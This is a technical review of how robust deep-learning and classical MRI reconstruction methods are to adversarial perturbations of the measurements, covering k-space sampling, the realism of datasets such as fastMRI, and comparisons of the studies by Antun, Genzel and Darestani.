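# Adversarial robustness of deep-learning MRI reconstruction on real clinical data

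## How MRI images are reconstructed from incomplete measurements

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) makes cross-sectional pictures of the body with magnetic fields and radio waves. It shows soft tissue well and involves no X-rays, so doctors use it for the brain, the joints, cancer and much else. An examination can easily take more than 30 minutes, and the patient has to lie still throughout. Since the 1990s engineers have shortened scans by taking fewer measurements and computing the missing ones. Around 2016 they began using deep neural networks, trained on earlier scans, for that computation.

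Adversarial robustness is a reconstruction method's ability to keep producing a correct image when its measurements change slightly in the most damaging way. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel note in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (2021) that an MRI scanner is a closed system with no attacker. But they study the worst case because a failing coil or a moving patient also disturbs the measurements, and the worst case bounds the harm from any disturbance of the same size.

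### K-space and the missing measurements

An MRI scanner's receiver coil, an antenna placed close to the body, picks up one combined signal from the whole slice. The scanner varies its magnetic fields so that each sample of this signal gives the strength of one spatial frequency, which is a pattern of stripes with a certain spacing and direction. These samples form a grid called k-space. Samples near its centre describe broad stripes, which carry overall brightness and contrast, while samples further out describe fine stripes, which carry edges and small detail. A calculation called the inverse Fourier transform adds the stripes together to produce the image.

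The scanner fills k-space line by line, and each line takes time. In *fastMRI*, which introduced the largest public collection of raw MRI data at the time, Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues (2018) report that an ordinary knee scan acquires four lines per repetition, with 2.2 to 3 seconds between repetitions. At that rate, 320 lines take three to four minutes, and a knee examination typically includes five such scans.

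A scanner can measure fewer lines by stopping at a lower maximum frequency, which gives a blurrier image, or by leaving gaps within the full range, which keeps the resolution but causes a different kind of damage, described below. All the methods in this report try to repair that damage. The acceleration factor R is how many times fewer measurements the scanner takes, so R = 4 means about a quarter. The scanner usually measures the centre of k-space without gaps. The fastMRI sampling patterns keep the central 8% of lines at R = 4 and the central 4% at R = 8, and spread the remaining measured lines over the outer region, randomly for knees and evenly for brains.

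Nearly all clinical scanners record with several coils at once. For coil number i the measurement model is

yᵢ = M F Sᵢ x + noise

Here x is the unknown image, written as a list with one complex number per pixel. Sᵢ multiplies each pixel by the sensitivity of coil i at that location, which falls off with distance from the coil. F is the two-dimensional Fourier transform, which converts the weighted image to k-space. M is the sampling mask, which keeps only the k-space lines that the scanner measured and is the same for every coil. yᵢ is the data that coil i records, including noise that researchers usually model as Gaussian. Stacking the data from all the coils gives the shorter form y = Ax + noise, where the forward operator A combines the sensitivities, the Fourier transform and the mask.

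An image of 320 by 320 pixels has 102,400 unknowns, but a single-coil scan at R = 4 supplies only about 25,600 equations. If Ah = 0, adding the image h to the true image x leaves every measurement unchanged, since A(x + h) = Ax. Infinitely many images therefore fit the same data. The images h for which Ah = 0 form the null space of A. For a single coil, these are all the images made up only of stripes that the scanner skipped.

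More coils help because each one weights the image differently and so adds equations. The 15 coils of the fastMRI knee scans in principle supply more than enough equations at R = 4, but neighbouring coils cover overlapping regions, so many of the equations are nearly the same and solving them amplifies the noise. Zbontar and colleagues put the usual clinical acceleration from extra coils alone at a factor of two to three. Beyond that, a method needs a rule for preferring one image to another that doesn't come from the measurements.

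### Classical reconstruction

The crudest method is zero-filling, which puts zeros in k-space wherever a measurement is missing, applies the inverse Fourier transform and takes the absolute value. If the scanner measures only the even-numbered lines, setting the odd ones to zero amounts to multiplying line k by ½(1 + (−1)ᵏ). The constant part gives the true image at half brightness. The alternating part adds an equally bright copy shifted by half the field of view, because flipping the sign of every other line in k-space shifts the image by that amount. *Parallel imaging and reconstruction techniques* (Bilgic and Cukur, 2023) describes this effect, called aliasing, as a halved field of view in which points half a field apart overlap. Random gaps produce many faint copies instead of one strong one, which looks more like noise. Before the absolute value is taken, the zero-filled image from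 a single coil agrees perfectly with every measurement despite these errors, so agreement with the data is a weak test of correctness.

SENSE, which Klaas Pruessmann and colleagues introduced in *SENSE* (1999), uses the coil sensitivities to separate the overlapping copies. If two overlapping pixels have true values of 10 and 5, and coil 1 has sensitivities of 0.9 and 0.2 at those pixels, it records 0.9 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 10, ignoring a common scale factor. Coil 2, with sensitivities of 0.3 and 0.8, records 7. Solving the two equations gives the original values, 10 and 5. With more coils than overlapping pixels, SENSE takes the least-squares solution. It needs an accurate map of each coil's sensitivity, and it works badly where the coils' sensitivities are too similar to separate the pixels.

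GRAPPA fills the gaps in k-space before any image is formed. Griswold, Jakob and colleagues, in *Generalized Autocalibrating Partially Parallel Acquisitions (GRAPPA)*, replaced the detailed sensitivity map with a few extra measured lines, normally at the centre of k-space. As Pal and Rathi (2022) explain in *A review and experimental evaluation of deep learning methods for MRI reconstruction*, the method hides some of these central lines, finds the weights that best predict them from neighbouring samples in all coils, and uses the same weights to predict the lines the scanner skipped. GRAPPA counts as classical here, although it fits parameters to data, because the weights come from the patient's own scan. *Parallel MR Imaging*, a 2012 review by Deshmane, Gulani and colleagues, sorts the algorithms into the same two types, those that start from the aliased images and those that start from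 the undersampled data.

Compressed sensing, which reached MRI in the mid-2000s, adds an assumption about what medical images look like. It searches for the image that minimises

½ Σᵢ ‖M F Sᵢ x − yᵢ‖² + λ R(x)

The sum is the data term, which grows as the image departs from the measurements. The function R(x), which is unrelated to the acceleration factor, penalises images that are not sparse, meaning those that need many non-zero numbers to describe them. One common choice adds up the absolute values of the image's wavelet coefficients, which describe it as a sum of localised patterns at several scales. Another, total variation, adds up the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours flat regions with sharp edges. An aliased image has a high penalty under either choice, since ghost copies and noise-like clutter take many numbers to describe.

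The weight λ has to be chosen, and it sets the balance between fitting the data and keeping the image sparse. On single-coil knee scans, Zbontar and colleagues got the best results in most cases with λ = 0.01 at R = 4, while 0.1 did slightly better at R = 8. Stronger penalties smoothed away fine texture, and total variation in particular tends to remove detail. A computer solves the problem in many small steps, each of which adjusts the image to fit the data a little better and be a little sparser.

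### Scoring an image against a reference

Choosing λ, training a network and comparing methods all require a score for how much a reconstruction v̂ differs from a reference image v, which normally comes from a full scan. Three scores are the most common in the literature, and *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) still reports all three.

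The normalised root mean square error (NRMSE), ‖v̂ − v‖ / ‖v‖, is the size of the error as a fraction of the size of the image. Some papers give its square, NMSE. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is 10 log₁₀(max(v)² / MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error per pixel. PSNR is measured in decibels, and higher is better. A tenfold cut in MSE adds 10 dB.

Both treat pixels one at a time. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two images, 7 by 7 pixels in the fastMRI version. If the windows have means m̂ and m, variances ŝ² and s², and covariance c, the score is

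(2m̂m + a)(2c + b) / ((m̂² + m² + a)(ŝ² + s² + b))

with small constants a and b to keep the division stable. The average over all windows is the score of the image, and two identical images score 1.

### Learned reconstruction

A learned method replaces the hand-written penalty with a neural network trained on pairs of undersampled measurements and full-scan images. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs are close to the full-scan images on average. The weights then stay fixed for every new patient.

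The simplest widely used version cleans up the aliased, zero-filled image with a U-Net, a convolutional network originally designed for outlining structures in biomedical images. One half of the network shrinks the image, which lets it combine information from distant regions, and the other half enlarges it again. Direct connections between the halves preserve fine detail. Zbontar and colleagues trained a U-Net on 973 knee scans to minimise the mean absolute error. On multi-coil test scans at R = 4, it reached an NMSE of 0.011, compared with 0.050 for compressed sensing with total variation. After receiving the zero-filled image, the network does not use the measurements y again, so it never checks the final image against them.

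Unrolled networks put that check back. They copy the repeated corrections of compressed sensing, but a trained network takes over the step that used to enforce sparsity. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, count them among the best-performing designs. The standard example in robustness research is the E2E-VarNet, which Sriram, Zbontar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *End-to-End Variational Networks for Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*. It works on k-space and repeats one update 12 times:

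kₜ₊₁ = kₜ − ηₜ M(kₜ − y) + G(kₜ)

The middle term is the data-consistency step. It compares the current estimate kₜ with the measurements at the positions the scanner sampled and moves it part of the way towards them, by a learned amount ηₜ. The last term, G, turns the estimate into a single image, passes that image through a U-Net and converts the result back into k-space for every coil. A smaller network estimates the coil sensitivities from the central lines of k-space. Sriram and colleagues trained all of the system's roughly 30 million parameters together to maximise SSIM. On brain scans at R = 4, the system reached an SSIM of 0.959, compared with 0.945 for a U-Net alone.

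The mask M in the update makes the data-consistency term zero at the positions the scanner skipped, so only G changes the estimate there. An unrolled network stays closer to the measurements than a plain U-Net does, but what it puts in the null space still comes from its training.

### Adversarial perturbations and how to search for them

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, give the definition that this report uses. Let Rec be any reconstruction method, learned or classical, and x a known image with noiseless measurements Ax. The adversarial perturbation is the e that

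maximises ‖Rec(Ax + e) − x‖ subject to ‖e‖ ≤ η

This perturbation is the change to the measurements, of size at most η, that causes the largest reconstruction error. Dividing η by ‖Ax‖ gives the relative noise level, so a level of 0.02 means a perturbation 2% as large as the measurements.

Other papers define the attack differently. Darestani and colleagues maximise the distance between the method's outputs with and without the perturbation, which leaves out the error it makes on clean data. Buğday and colleagues steer the output towards a chosen false image and limit the largest single entry of e instead of its overall size. Results under different definitions are not directly comparable.

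No formula gives the maximiser for a deep network, so researchers search for it. The usual procedure is projected gradient descent (strictly an ascent here, since the error is to grow):

1. Start from a small random perturbation within the size limit.
2. Run the reconstruction and compute the gradient, which says how the error would respond to a small change in each measurement.
3. Move the perturbation a short step in the direction that raises the error fastest.
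4. If it now exceeds the limit, shrink it back to the limit, and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds the researcher restarts from another random point and finally keeps the worst perturbation from all the runs.

The search can miss the largest error because the error, as a function of e, has many separate peaks, and each run climbs towards one near its start. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this procedure standard for image classifiers and conceded that nobody can be certain of having found the most adversarial example. However, their 100,000 restarts on the same picture ended at peaks of similar height, which is fairly reassuring. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that a fixed step size often leaves the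 search stuck on a plateau. When they re-tested more than 50 published classifiers with a stronger mix of attacks, all but one turned out less robust than reported.

The search therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error. It can prove that a method has a weakness but not that it lacks one, because a small error may only mean that the search was poor. This matters most when a learned method is compared with a classical one. Software computes gradients through a network automatically, but compressed sensing involves a long minimisation whose gradient is much harder to compute. Genzel and colleagues rewrote the minimisation as a chain of network-like layers and had to cut the number of iterations to make the calculation feasible. Darestani and colleagues optimised the image and the perturbation together, then ran the ordinary reconstruction on the result. They warn that a search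 may find the worst case for one method and miss it for another, so small differences between methods mean little.

The idea of an adversarial perturbation comes from classification, where each input gets one of a short list of labels. If an image lies close to the decision boundary between two labels, a tiny perturbation can change its label. Reconstruction has no such boundary, because its output is an image whose pixel values change continuously with the measurements, although the change can be steep. The effect of an attack on a reconstruction is therefore a matter of degree, so Genzel and colleagues plot the relative error against the relative noise level, for adversarial perturbations and for random noise of the same size.

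## What counts as real clinical data in these tests

An attack needs measurements to perturb and, under most definitions, a true image to compare the reconstruction with. Researchers have used sources ranging from computer-drawn images to raw scanner data from patients. A result on drawn images may not hold for patients, so interpreting a finding requires knowing which data it came from.

### From drawn phantoms to commercial products

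Drawn phantoms are the least realistic data. Genzel and colleagues generated images of overlapping ellipses and computed k-space samples along 40 radial lines through the centre of k-space. The true image is known exactly, and any number of images can be generated. However, the images contain no anatomy, and the measurements involve no coils, scanner noise or movement. Ellipses also suit total variation unusually well because they are nearly flat regions with sharp edges.

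A more realistic test computes the measurements, or k-space, from a finished patient image with a Fourier transform. The anatomy is real, but a finished image normally keeps only the magnitude of each complex pixel (its brightness) and drops the phase (its angle). The computed k-space is then symmetric, so each sample determines the one opposite it, which makes reconstruction easier than it is from raw data, as Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022) point out in *Implicit data crimes*. The finished image also lacks the separate signals from each coil, and it includes the scanner's noise even though the test treats it as the correct answer. In 2018 Zbontar and colleagues wrote that most research used k-space computed from finished images. Raw data are still the exception in brain imaging. Of the 263 studies that Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based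 Brain MRI Reconstruction*, 109 named a public dataset and only 34 named a raw k-space collection.

Emulated single-coil data come from raw multi-coil recordings. Zbontar and colleagues add the coil signals together with weights chosen so that the resulting image fits the reference as closely as possible. The data remain complex-valued and contain recorded noise, but lose the coils' separate views and the extra equations these supply. Zbontar and colleagues offered this version to help newcomers and because some single-coil machines are still in use. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2021) explain in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* that the organisers dropped the single-coil track in 2020 because it was too far from clinical practice, although it had attracted the most interest the year before.

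Raw multi-coil data keep the phase, the signal from each coil and the noise. Researchers usually undersample them retrospectively, deleting lines from a full scan so that the full scan can serve as the reference. This leaves out the effects of actually scanning faster. A patient moves differently during a shorter scan, and a scanner that skips lines records the remaining ones at different moments in the decay of the signal, which changes the contrast. The full scan is also an imperfect reference because it gives the patient more time to move.

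A prospectively accelerated scan includes these effects, but it has no exact reference, because movement alone would make a second, full scan of the same patient differ. Some hospital data are accelerated during the scan and then undersampled further afterward. *Accelerating Stroke MRI with Diffusion Probabilistic Models through Large-Scale Pre-training* (2026) used scans of 80 patients taken at about R = 2 in routine stroke care, then deleted half of the acquired data to reach about R = 4.

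The most realistic test would use a commercial product on its own scanner, with all the vendor's processing in place. That processing can begin before the raw data are saved. Muckley and colleagues found that a GE scanner automatically removed extra samples of the kind present in their Siemens training data.

### FastMRI and its pathology labels

Much of the adversarial research uses fastMRI, a joint project of NYU Langone Health and Facebook AI Research. Zbontar and colleagues describe 1,594 raw knee scans from four Siemens scanner models, three with a field strength of 3 tesla and one with 1.5 tesla. All the knee scans show coronal slices, which run parallel to the front of the body. Half use fat suppression, a setting that darkens fatty tissue. The 6,970 raw brain scans come from 11 Siemens magnets at five clinical sites and show horizontal slices in several common types of contrast.

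The collection also has 20,000 knee and brain examinations in DICOM, the standard format for finished medical images. Their raw data no longer exist. A Fourier transform of the images does not recover that data, because the vendor's software has altered the images and most of the scans were already accelerated.

NYU Langone's *fastMRI Dataset* page now also lists 312 prostate and 300 breast examinations, all at 3 tesla. The breast scans follow a contrast agent through the tissue and, according to CAI2R's *FastMRI Dataset Adds Breast Imaging Data*, sample k-space radially. These additions cover more anatomy but no new vendors. *Improving Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI With Data Filtering* (2025) lists the knee, prostate and breast sets as Siemens data. The 2020 challenge added 329 scans from GE and Philips machines, but the Philips scans were of volunteers rather than patients, and the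 organisers had no plans to release the challenge data.

The original release did not record what was wrong with each patient. In *fastMRI+*, Zhao, Yaman and colleagues (2021) added labelled boxes around visible abnormalities, so an attack can target a real lesion. They reviewed 1,172 knee scans and drew 16,154 boxes in 22 categories. Common injuries dominate the knee labels. 663 patients have a labelled meniscus tear, but only three have a severe sprain of the posterior cruciate ligament. They also labelled 1,001 of 5,847 brain scans, with 7,570 boxes in 30 categories.

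One radiologist labelled all the knees and another all the brains, so disagreement between readers cannot be measured. Each saw only one series of images per examination, whereas a diagnosis usually draws on several planes and contrasts, so some abnormalities are probably missing from the labels. The labels cover most of the knee data. *Self-Auditing Residual Drifting for Pathology-Preserving Accelerated Knee MRI* (2026) matched 815 of 973 knee scans to them.

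Acute stroke is the most serious gap. Mai and colleagues note that fastMRI+ labels lacunar infarcts (small, deep strokes) in 32 patients, but that no label separates a fresh stroke from an old one. None of the 30 brain categories is a haemorrhage. Radiologists identify a fresh stroke on diffusion-weighted images, which the labelled brain series do not include, so more labelling would not solve the problem. The collection contains stroke patients, since Muckley and colleagues chose some for their radiologists to judge. Two public stroke collections, ISLES and ATLAS, supply only processed images without raw k-space. A method can therefore do well on every public benchmark without being tested on a labelled acute stroke.

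### Simulated measurements from fastMRI images

Genzel and colleagues title one of their case studies "MRI on Real-World Data (fastMRI)". They took the 796 knee scans without fat suppression, combined the coils of each full scan into one magnitude image of 320 by 320 pixels, and used these images as the ground truth. From each image they computed single-coil k-space samples along 50 radial lines, which gave 17,178 of the 102,400 possible samples, or about R = 6. The scanners had recorded parallel lines, so the radial measurements were simulated.

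Genzel and colleagues made this choice, according to a footnote, because the emulated single-coil data produced poorer images and total variation needed good ones to be a competitive benchmark. This is a sensible way to compare two kinds of algorithm on real anatomy, but it gives much weaker evidence about performance on a clinical scanner. The direction of the bias is hard to guess because having one coil makes reconstruction harder, while measurements without scanner noise make it easier. They also ran a smaller experiment on the emulated single-coil data at R = 4, with parallel lines.

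Researchers still simulate k-space from images, and the name of a dataset does not reveal whether they did. *Vision-Language Model-Guided Deep Unrolling Enables Personalized, Fast MRI* (2026) reports experiments on multi-coil fastMRI data, but for the brain scans, the researchers turned the raw data into images, cropped them to a uniform size, and simulated new k-space and coil sensitivities from the crops.

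### The inverse crime

Mathematicians call it an inverse crime to test a reconstruction method on data simulated with the same model the method uses. Such a test leaves out every mismatch between the model and a real scanner, including noise. Genzel and colleagues also apply the term to training, and argue that even real measurements can lead to the same fault.

Suppose a full scan records the noisy data ỹ. The reference image is x = A_full⁻¹ỹ, where A_full is the forward operator of the full scan, so x contains the noise too. Retrospective undersampling keeps some of the samples, y = Pỹ, where P selects them. Substituting ỹ = A_full x gives

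y = P A_full x = Ax

The noise term has disappeared because the scanner's noise is in both y and x, so the training pairs fit the noiseless model exactly. With several coils, the same holds for each coil's image before the images are combined. A network trained on such pairs learns to rely completely on its measurements. Genzel and colleagues found that this can make reconstruction accurate but unstable, and they recommend jittering as a remedy.

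Because of the inverse crime, a network's failure under attack may come from noiseless training rather than from deep learning itself. Genzel and colleagues suspected this of the networks that Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) attacked in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*. Noiseless training cannot be the whole explanation, because Antun and colleagues state that one of those networks, AUTOMAP, was trained with added white noise.

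### Hidden processing in public images

Shimron and colleagues measured how much a related fault can inflate ordinary scores. They processed raw fastMRI data in ways that scanners and databases commonly do, then treated the results as if they were new full scans. They tested compressed sensing, an unrolled network called MoDL, and dictionary learning, which builds the image from small patches learned from the same scan. They tuned and trained each method separately on each version of the data.

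The first kind of processing was zero-padding. Many scanners surround the measured k-space with zeros, which gives the image a finer grid of pixels but no new information, and then combine the coils into a magnitude image. If a researcher transforms that image back, the resulting k-space looks fully sampled, but the true measurements occupy only its centre. Most sampling masks are denser at the centre, so they capture more of the true data, and the effective acceleration is far lower than the stated one. When padding doubled the grid size, a nominal R = 6 was effectively R = 4.1 with a mask weighted mildly towards the centre, and R = 2.6 with one weighted strongly towards it.

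At a nominal R = 4, this doubling lowered the NRMSE by 26 to 42%, depending on the method and the mask. The network's error fell from 0.0114 to 0.0068 under the strongly centred mask. The error of compressed sensing also fell, by 26 to 34%, so the bias is not limited to learned methods.

The second kind was JPEG compression, which removes fine detail to save space. The largest artificial improvement reported is 48% in the paper's abstract but 67% in its detailed results, for heavily compressed images reconstructed by compressed sensing at R = 2. The scores improved even though the images looked worse, because compression had also simplified the reference.

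The benefit disappears on raw data. When Shimron and colleagues gave unpadded images to networks trained on zero-padded ones, the networks did up to 47% worse and blurred fine details in the meniscus. The main comparison used 122 test slices from only seven people, and all the experiments used single-coil magnitude images. They also applied the processing themselves, so their figures show how large the bias can be but not how often it occurs in published work. They did not run adversarial attacks, but testing an attack on padded data would involve an easier reconstruction problem than the stated acceleration implies, which could make a method look more stable than it is.

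### Where the adversarial studies stand

The strongest data in this literature are raw multi-coil scans with lines deleted afterwards. Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022) used such scans of the knee in *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, and took their targets from the fastMRI+ bounding boxes. They limited the perturbation separately for each coil, whereas Darestani and colleagues set one limit for the whole measurement. Their test was less realistic in simulating patient rotation by turning the completed scan and in attacking reduced versions of the U-Net and the E2E-VarNet. The published networks had already been trained on the validation scans, and the references for the test scans are private, so Morshuis and colleagues had to retrain the networks themselves, using smaller computers.

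Buğday and colleagues ran the published, full-size networks on emulated single-coil and raw multi-coil data. Antun and colleagues showed individual examples instead of averages and described even their 15-coil test as a simulation.

| Type of data | Study and images | Coils | Acceleration (R) | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn phantoms | Genzel and colleagues, ellipses | 1 | about 6 | 50 |
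| Simulated measurements | Antun and colleagues, brain (AUTOMAP) | 1 | about 1.7 | examples |
| Simulated measurements | Antun and colleagues, heart (Deep MRI) | 1 | about 3 | examples |
| Simulated measurements | Antun and colleagues, knee (MRI-VN) | 15 | about 7 | examples |
| Simulated measurements | Genzel and colleagues, fastMRI knee | 1 | about 6 | 30 |
| Emulated single-coil | Genzel and colleagues, fastMRI knee | 1 | 4 | 1 example |
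| Emulated single-coil | Buğday and colleagues, fastMRI knee | 1 | not given with the scores | average over the dataset |
| Raw multi-coil, retrospective | Morshuis and colleagues, fastMRI knee | 15 | 4 and 8 | not stated |
| Raw multi-coil, retrospective | Buğday and colleagues, fastMRI knee and brain | several | not given with the scores | average over the dataset |
| Prospectively accelerated | none of these studies | – | – | – |
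| Commercial product | none of these studies | – | – | – |

The attacks of Buğday and colleagues and of Darestani and colleagues need no reference image, so the lack of one does not rule out an attack on a prospective scan. Commercial products are harder to test because the tester has to feed altered measurements into the vendor's software. Mai and colleagues note that commercial systems do not export the raw k-space or the coil sensitivities, so an outside researcher would need the manufacturer's help.

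## Adversarial noise in learned and classical reconstruction

Evidence that learned methods are sensitive to adversarial noise does not establish that they are more sensitive than classical methods. A researcher can show sensitivity by finding a small perturbation that badly damages a network's output. Showing greater sensitivity also requires attacking a classical method, with perturbations designed for that method and a search of similar quality. The study that started the debate attacked only the networks.

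### Six networks and three tests

Antun and colleagues posted their study in 2019 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2020. They tested six networks, four for MRI and two for computed tomography (CT). They trained DAGAN and MRI-VN themselves, using the developers' instructions or code. The developers had already trained the other four.

In the main test, they searched for a change r to the image x that maximises

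½‖f(Ax + Ar) − f(Ax)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

where f is the network and A the forward operator. The first part grows as the output moves away from the unperturbed output, and the second penalises large changes. A higher λ keeps r smaller, but nothing fixes its size in advance. They climbed towards a maximum by gradient ascent and stopped early when they wanted a weaker perturbation.

Another test added clearly visible details, such as card suits or the words "CAN U SEE IT", to the image and checked whether they survived reconstruction. These non-adversarial details show whether a network can reproduce small features absent from its training images. The last test changed the number of measurements, because a user might select a different acceleration from the one used in training and because more data should improve the image.

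| Network | Training images and sampling | Tiny perturbation | Added symbols or letters | More measurements than in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | brain, 1 coil, 60% | noise-like damage that hides detail | recovered | not tested |
| DAGAN | brain, 1 coil, 20% | no result shown | badly blurred | worse image |
| Deep MRI | heart, 1 coil, 33% | severe false structures | recovered | better image |
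| MRI-VN | knee, 15 coils, 15% | misleading artefacts | partly lost | no improvement |
| Ell 50 | CT, drawn ellipses, 50 views | no result shown | lost completely | much worse image |
| Med 50 | CT, patients, 50 views | milder but clear artefacts | no result shown | worse image |

Deep MRI gave the most worrying result. Antun and colleagues attacked it with three perturbations of increasing size, taken after 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 search steps. The largest distorted the heart so badly that a doctor would reject the image, but the smallest, though invisible in the input, produced a false structure that looked anatomically possible.

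Antun and colleagues placed a heart symbol in a brain image and reconstructed the image with AUTOMAP. As the perturbation grew, the symbol faded into what looked like ordinary scanner noise. Doctors see such noise all the time, so they would not take it as a sign that a detail was missing.

MRI-VN is the closest of the six to clinical scanning because it uses 15 coils. However, Antun and colleagues tested it on a harder task than it was designed for. They trained it to work from 15% of the measurements, whereas its developers had used 25% and 33%.

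No network passed every test. Deep MRI reproduced symbols it had never seen, even from 25% of the measurements, and it was the only network that improved with more data. It was also among the most sensitive to tiny perturbations. More generally, Antun and colleagues noticed that networks that were very stable to tiny perturbations tended to be very unstable to added details, and vice versa.

The perturbations that ruined the networks' images had little effect on compressed sensing reconstructions from the same data. The comparison for the single-coil networks used a method that combines total variation with shearlets, which are direction-sensitive relatives of wavelets, and the comparison for MRI-VN used wavelets. The perturbed measurements therefore still contained enough information for a good image, so the networks' failures were not an unavoidable result of missing data.

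But Antun and colleagues had optimised every perturbation against a network. A perturbation designed for Deep MRI exploits that network's weaknesses, and there is little reason to expect compressed sensing to share them. The comparison therefore does not show whether another perturbation of the same size would have damaged compressed sensing just as badly. Their experiment supports the weaker claim for the networks they tested, but not the stronger one. They also accepted that such failures might be rare in practice and called for large statistical tests to check.

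### An attack on total variation

In 2020, Genzel and colleagues trained more than 25 networks for several reconstruction problems and attacked both the networks and total variation in the same way. They chose total variation for comparison because theory guarantees its stability under suitable conditions. If the image has few brightness changes and the measurements are well chosen, the reconstruction error is at most a constant times the size of the noise. It would therefore be hard to call a network unstable if it did as well as total variation under attack.

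The networks had three main designs: a plain U-Net, a related network called Tiramisu with many more internal connections, and an unrolled network called ItNet. Some versions of the U-Net and Tiramisu learned the conversion from k-space to image instead of using the inverse Fourier transform. Genzel and colleagues trained all of them with jittering.

The table gives the average reconstruction error as a percentage of the size of the true image. The ellipse results cover 50 test images, and the knee results cover 30 images with k-space simulated along 50 radial lines, about 17% of a full scan.

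| Images | Noise | Total variation | U-Net | Tiramisu | Unrolled network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipses | none | 0.44 | 2.94 | 1.74 | 1.45 |
| Ellipses | 1% adversarial | 4.34 | 5.70 | 4.85 | 4.21 |
| Ellipses | 3% adversarial | 9.96 | 10.88 | 10.42 | 9.37 |
| Ellipses | 8% adversarial | 20.72 | 20.41 | 20.39 | 18.98 |
| Ellipses | 8% random | 5.52 | 3.72 | 2.70 | 2.50 |
| fastMRI knees | none | 8.39 | 8.18 | 7.97 | 7.08 |
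| fastMRI knees | 1% adversarial | 10.34 | 8.67 | 8.58 | 7.67 |
| fastMRI knees | 2% adversarial | 12.35 | 9.38 | 9.52 | 8.59 |
| fastMRI knees | 2.5% adversarial | 12.96 | 9.84 | 10.16 | 9.20 |

Without noise, total variation reconstructed ellipses nearly perfectly, as expected for images made of flat regions. At 1% adversarial noise, the unrolled network was already slightly better, and at 8% all the methods had errors of around 20%. Random noise of the same size did far less harm. At 8%, errors with random noise were about 15 percentage points lower for total variation and 16 to 18 points lower for the networks, so a large gap between worst-case and typical errors is not unique to deep learning.

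On knee images, the networks did better than total variation at every noise level. As adversarial noise increased from zero to 2.5%, the error rose by 4.6 points for total variation, 1.7 for the U-Net and 2.1 for the unrolled network. SSIM fell from 0.78 to 0.68 for total variation and from 0.80 to 0.77 for the U-Net.

These increases can understate how much the perturbation changed the image. Even without noise, the U-Net had an error of 8.2% because of the missing measurements. If a new error of 5.5% pointed in an unrelated direction, the total would rise by less than two points, to √(8.2² + 5.5²) ≈ 9.9%. The same applies to total variation, so this does not reverse the comparison.

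The images also deteriorated in different ways. Total variation smeared fine detail into patches that Genzel and colleagues compare to an oil painting. The networks' images stayed sharp, and the central part of the knee, which matters most for diagnosis, was largely unaffected, but at high noise levels small vessel-like structures appeared in the surrounding fat. A doctor can see that a smeared image is poor but gets no such warning from a sharp image with extra vessels, and the average error does not capture this difference.

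### How fair the comparison was

A search gives only a lower bound on the worst error, so the conclusion depends on which method's worst case it was more likely to miss. Genzel and colleagues used a shortened calculation for total variation, which probably weakened the attack on it. A better attack could only raise total variation's error and make the networks look better by comparison.

A search that missed the worst perturbations for the networks would be a more serious problem. As a check, Genzel and colleagues ran the same search on an unrolled network that they had trained without jittering, in a small test with handwritten digits. The network's error rose suddenly at about 15% noise. The search can therefore detect an unstable network, but this does not prove that it found the worst perturbation for the stable ones.

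Genzel and colleagues also gave total variation an advantage by tuning its penalty weight to the size of the noise, while each network kept the same weights at every noise level. Total variation would not have this advantage in a hospital, where nobody knows in advance how large a disturbance will be.

The choice of total variation matters more. Total variation suits ellipses very well, and the methods performed similarly on them. It suits knees less well and suited the handwritten digits poorly. At 10% adversarial noise, its error on the digits was 51%, against 18% for the unrolled network. The networks' advantage was largest where total variation's assumption fitted the images worst, so a classical method with a better description of knee anatomy might have narrowed the gap.

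Genzel and colleagues concluded that, in every setting, they could find learned methods at least as robust as total variation, but they did not claim this for every network. The knee result is a strong counterexample to the idea that deep learning always involves a trade-off between accuracy and stability, although it comes from simulated single-coil measurements.

### Four methods on raw knee data

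Darestani and colleagues ran the comparison on raw multi-coil data in 2021. They took ten random knee scans from the fastMRI validation set, undersampled them to R = 4 by removing k-space lines, and attacked four reconstruction methods. Two were trained networks, the U-Net and the E2E-VarNet. The third was compressed sensing with a wavelet penalty. The fourth was ConvDecoder, a neural network that is not trained on earlier scans. It starts with random weights for every patient and adjusts them until its output fits that patient's measurements.

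For the trained networks they used projected gradient descent. For compressed sensing they adjusted an image x and a perturbation z together to minimise

½‖Ax − (Ax* + z)‖² + λ‖Hx‖₁ − β‖x − x*‖²

where x* is the true image and H is the wavelet transform. The first two terms are those of ordinary compressed sensing, applied to the perturbed measurements. The last term rewards images that are far from the truth. The procedure therefore looks for a perturbation that makes a wrong image attractive to compressed sensing. Darestani and colleagues then discarded the image, kept the perturbation and ran the normal reconstruction to see how much damage it did. They used a similar procedure for ConvDecoder.

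All four methods lost a lot of quality under perturbations made specifically for each of them, up to 8% the size of the measurements. Replacing the wavelets with two other common sparse image representations made little difference. These results contradict the idea that compressed sensing is immune to adversarial noise.

Darestani and colleagues also tested each perturbation on the other three methods. The perturbations designed for the U-Net had only a mild effect on compressed sensing, as Antun and colleagues had found with their networks. But those designed for compressed sensing badly degraded its reconstructions and had only a mild effect on the U-Net. If the researchers had attacked only one of these two methods, they could have concluded that the other was the stable one.

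The curves from Darestani and colleagues suggest that ConvDecoder did slightly better than the U-Net and compressed sensing, which did slightly better than the E2E-VarNet. They declined to treat this as a ranking, because their searches may have come closer to the worst case for some methods than for others. The order is also doubtful because they used different search procedures for trained and untrained methods, and ten images are too few to settle small differences.

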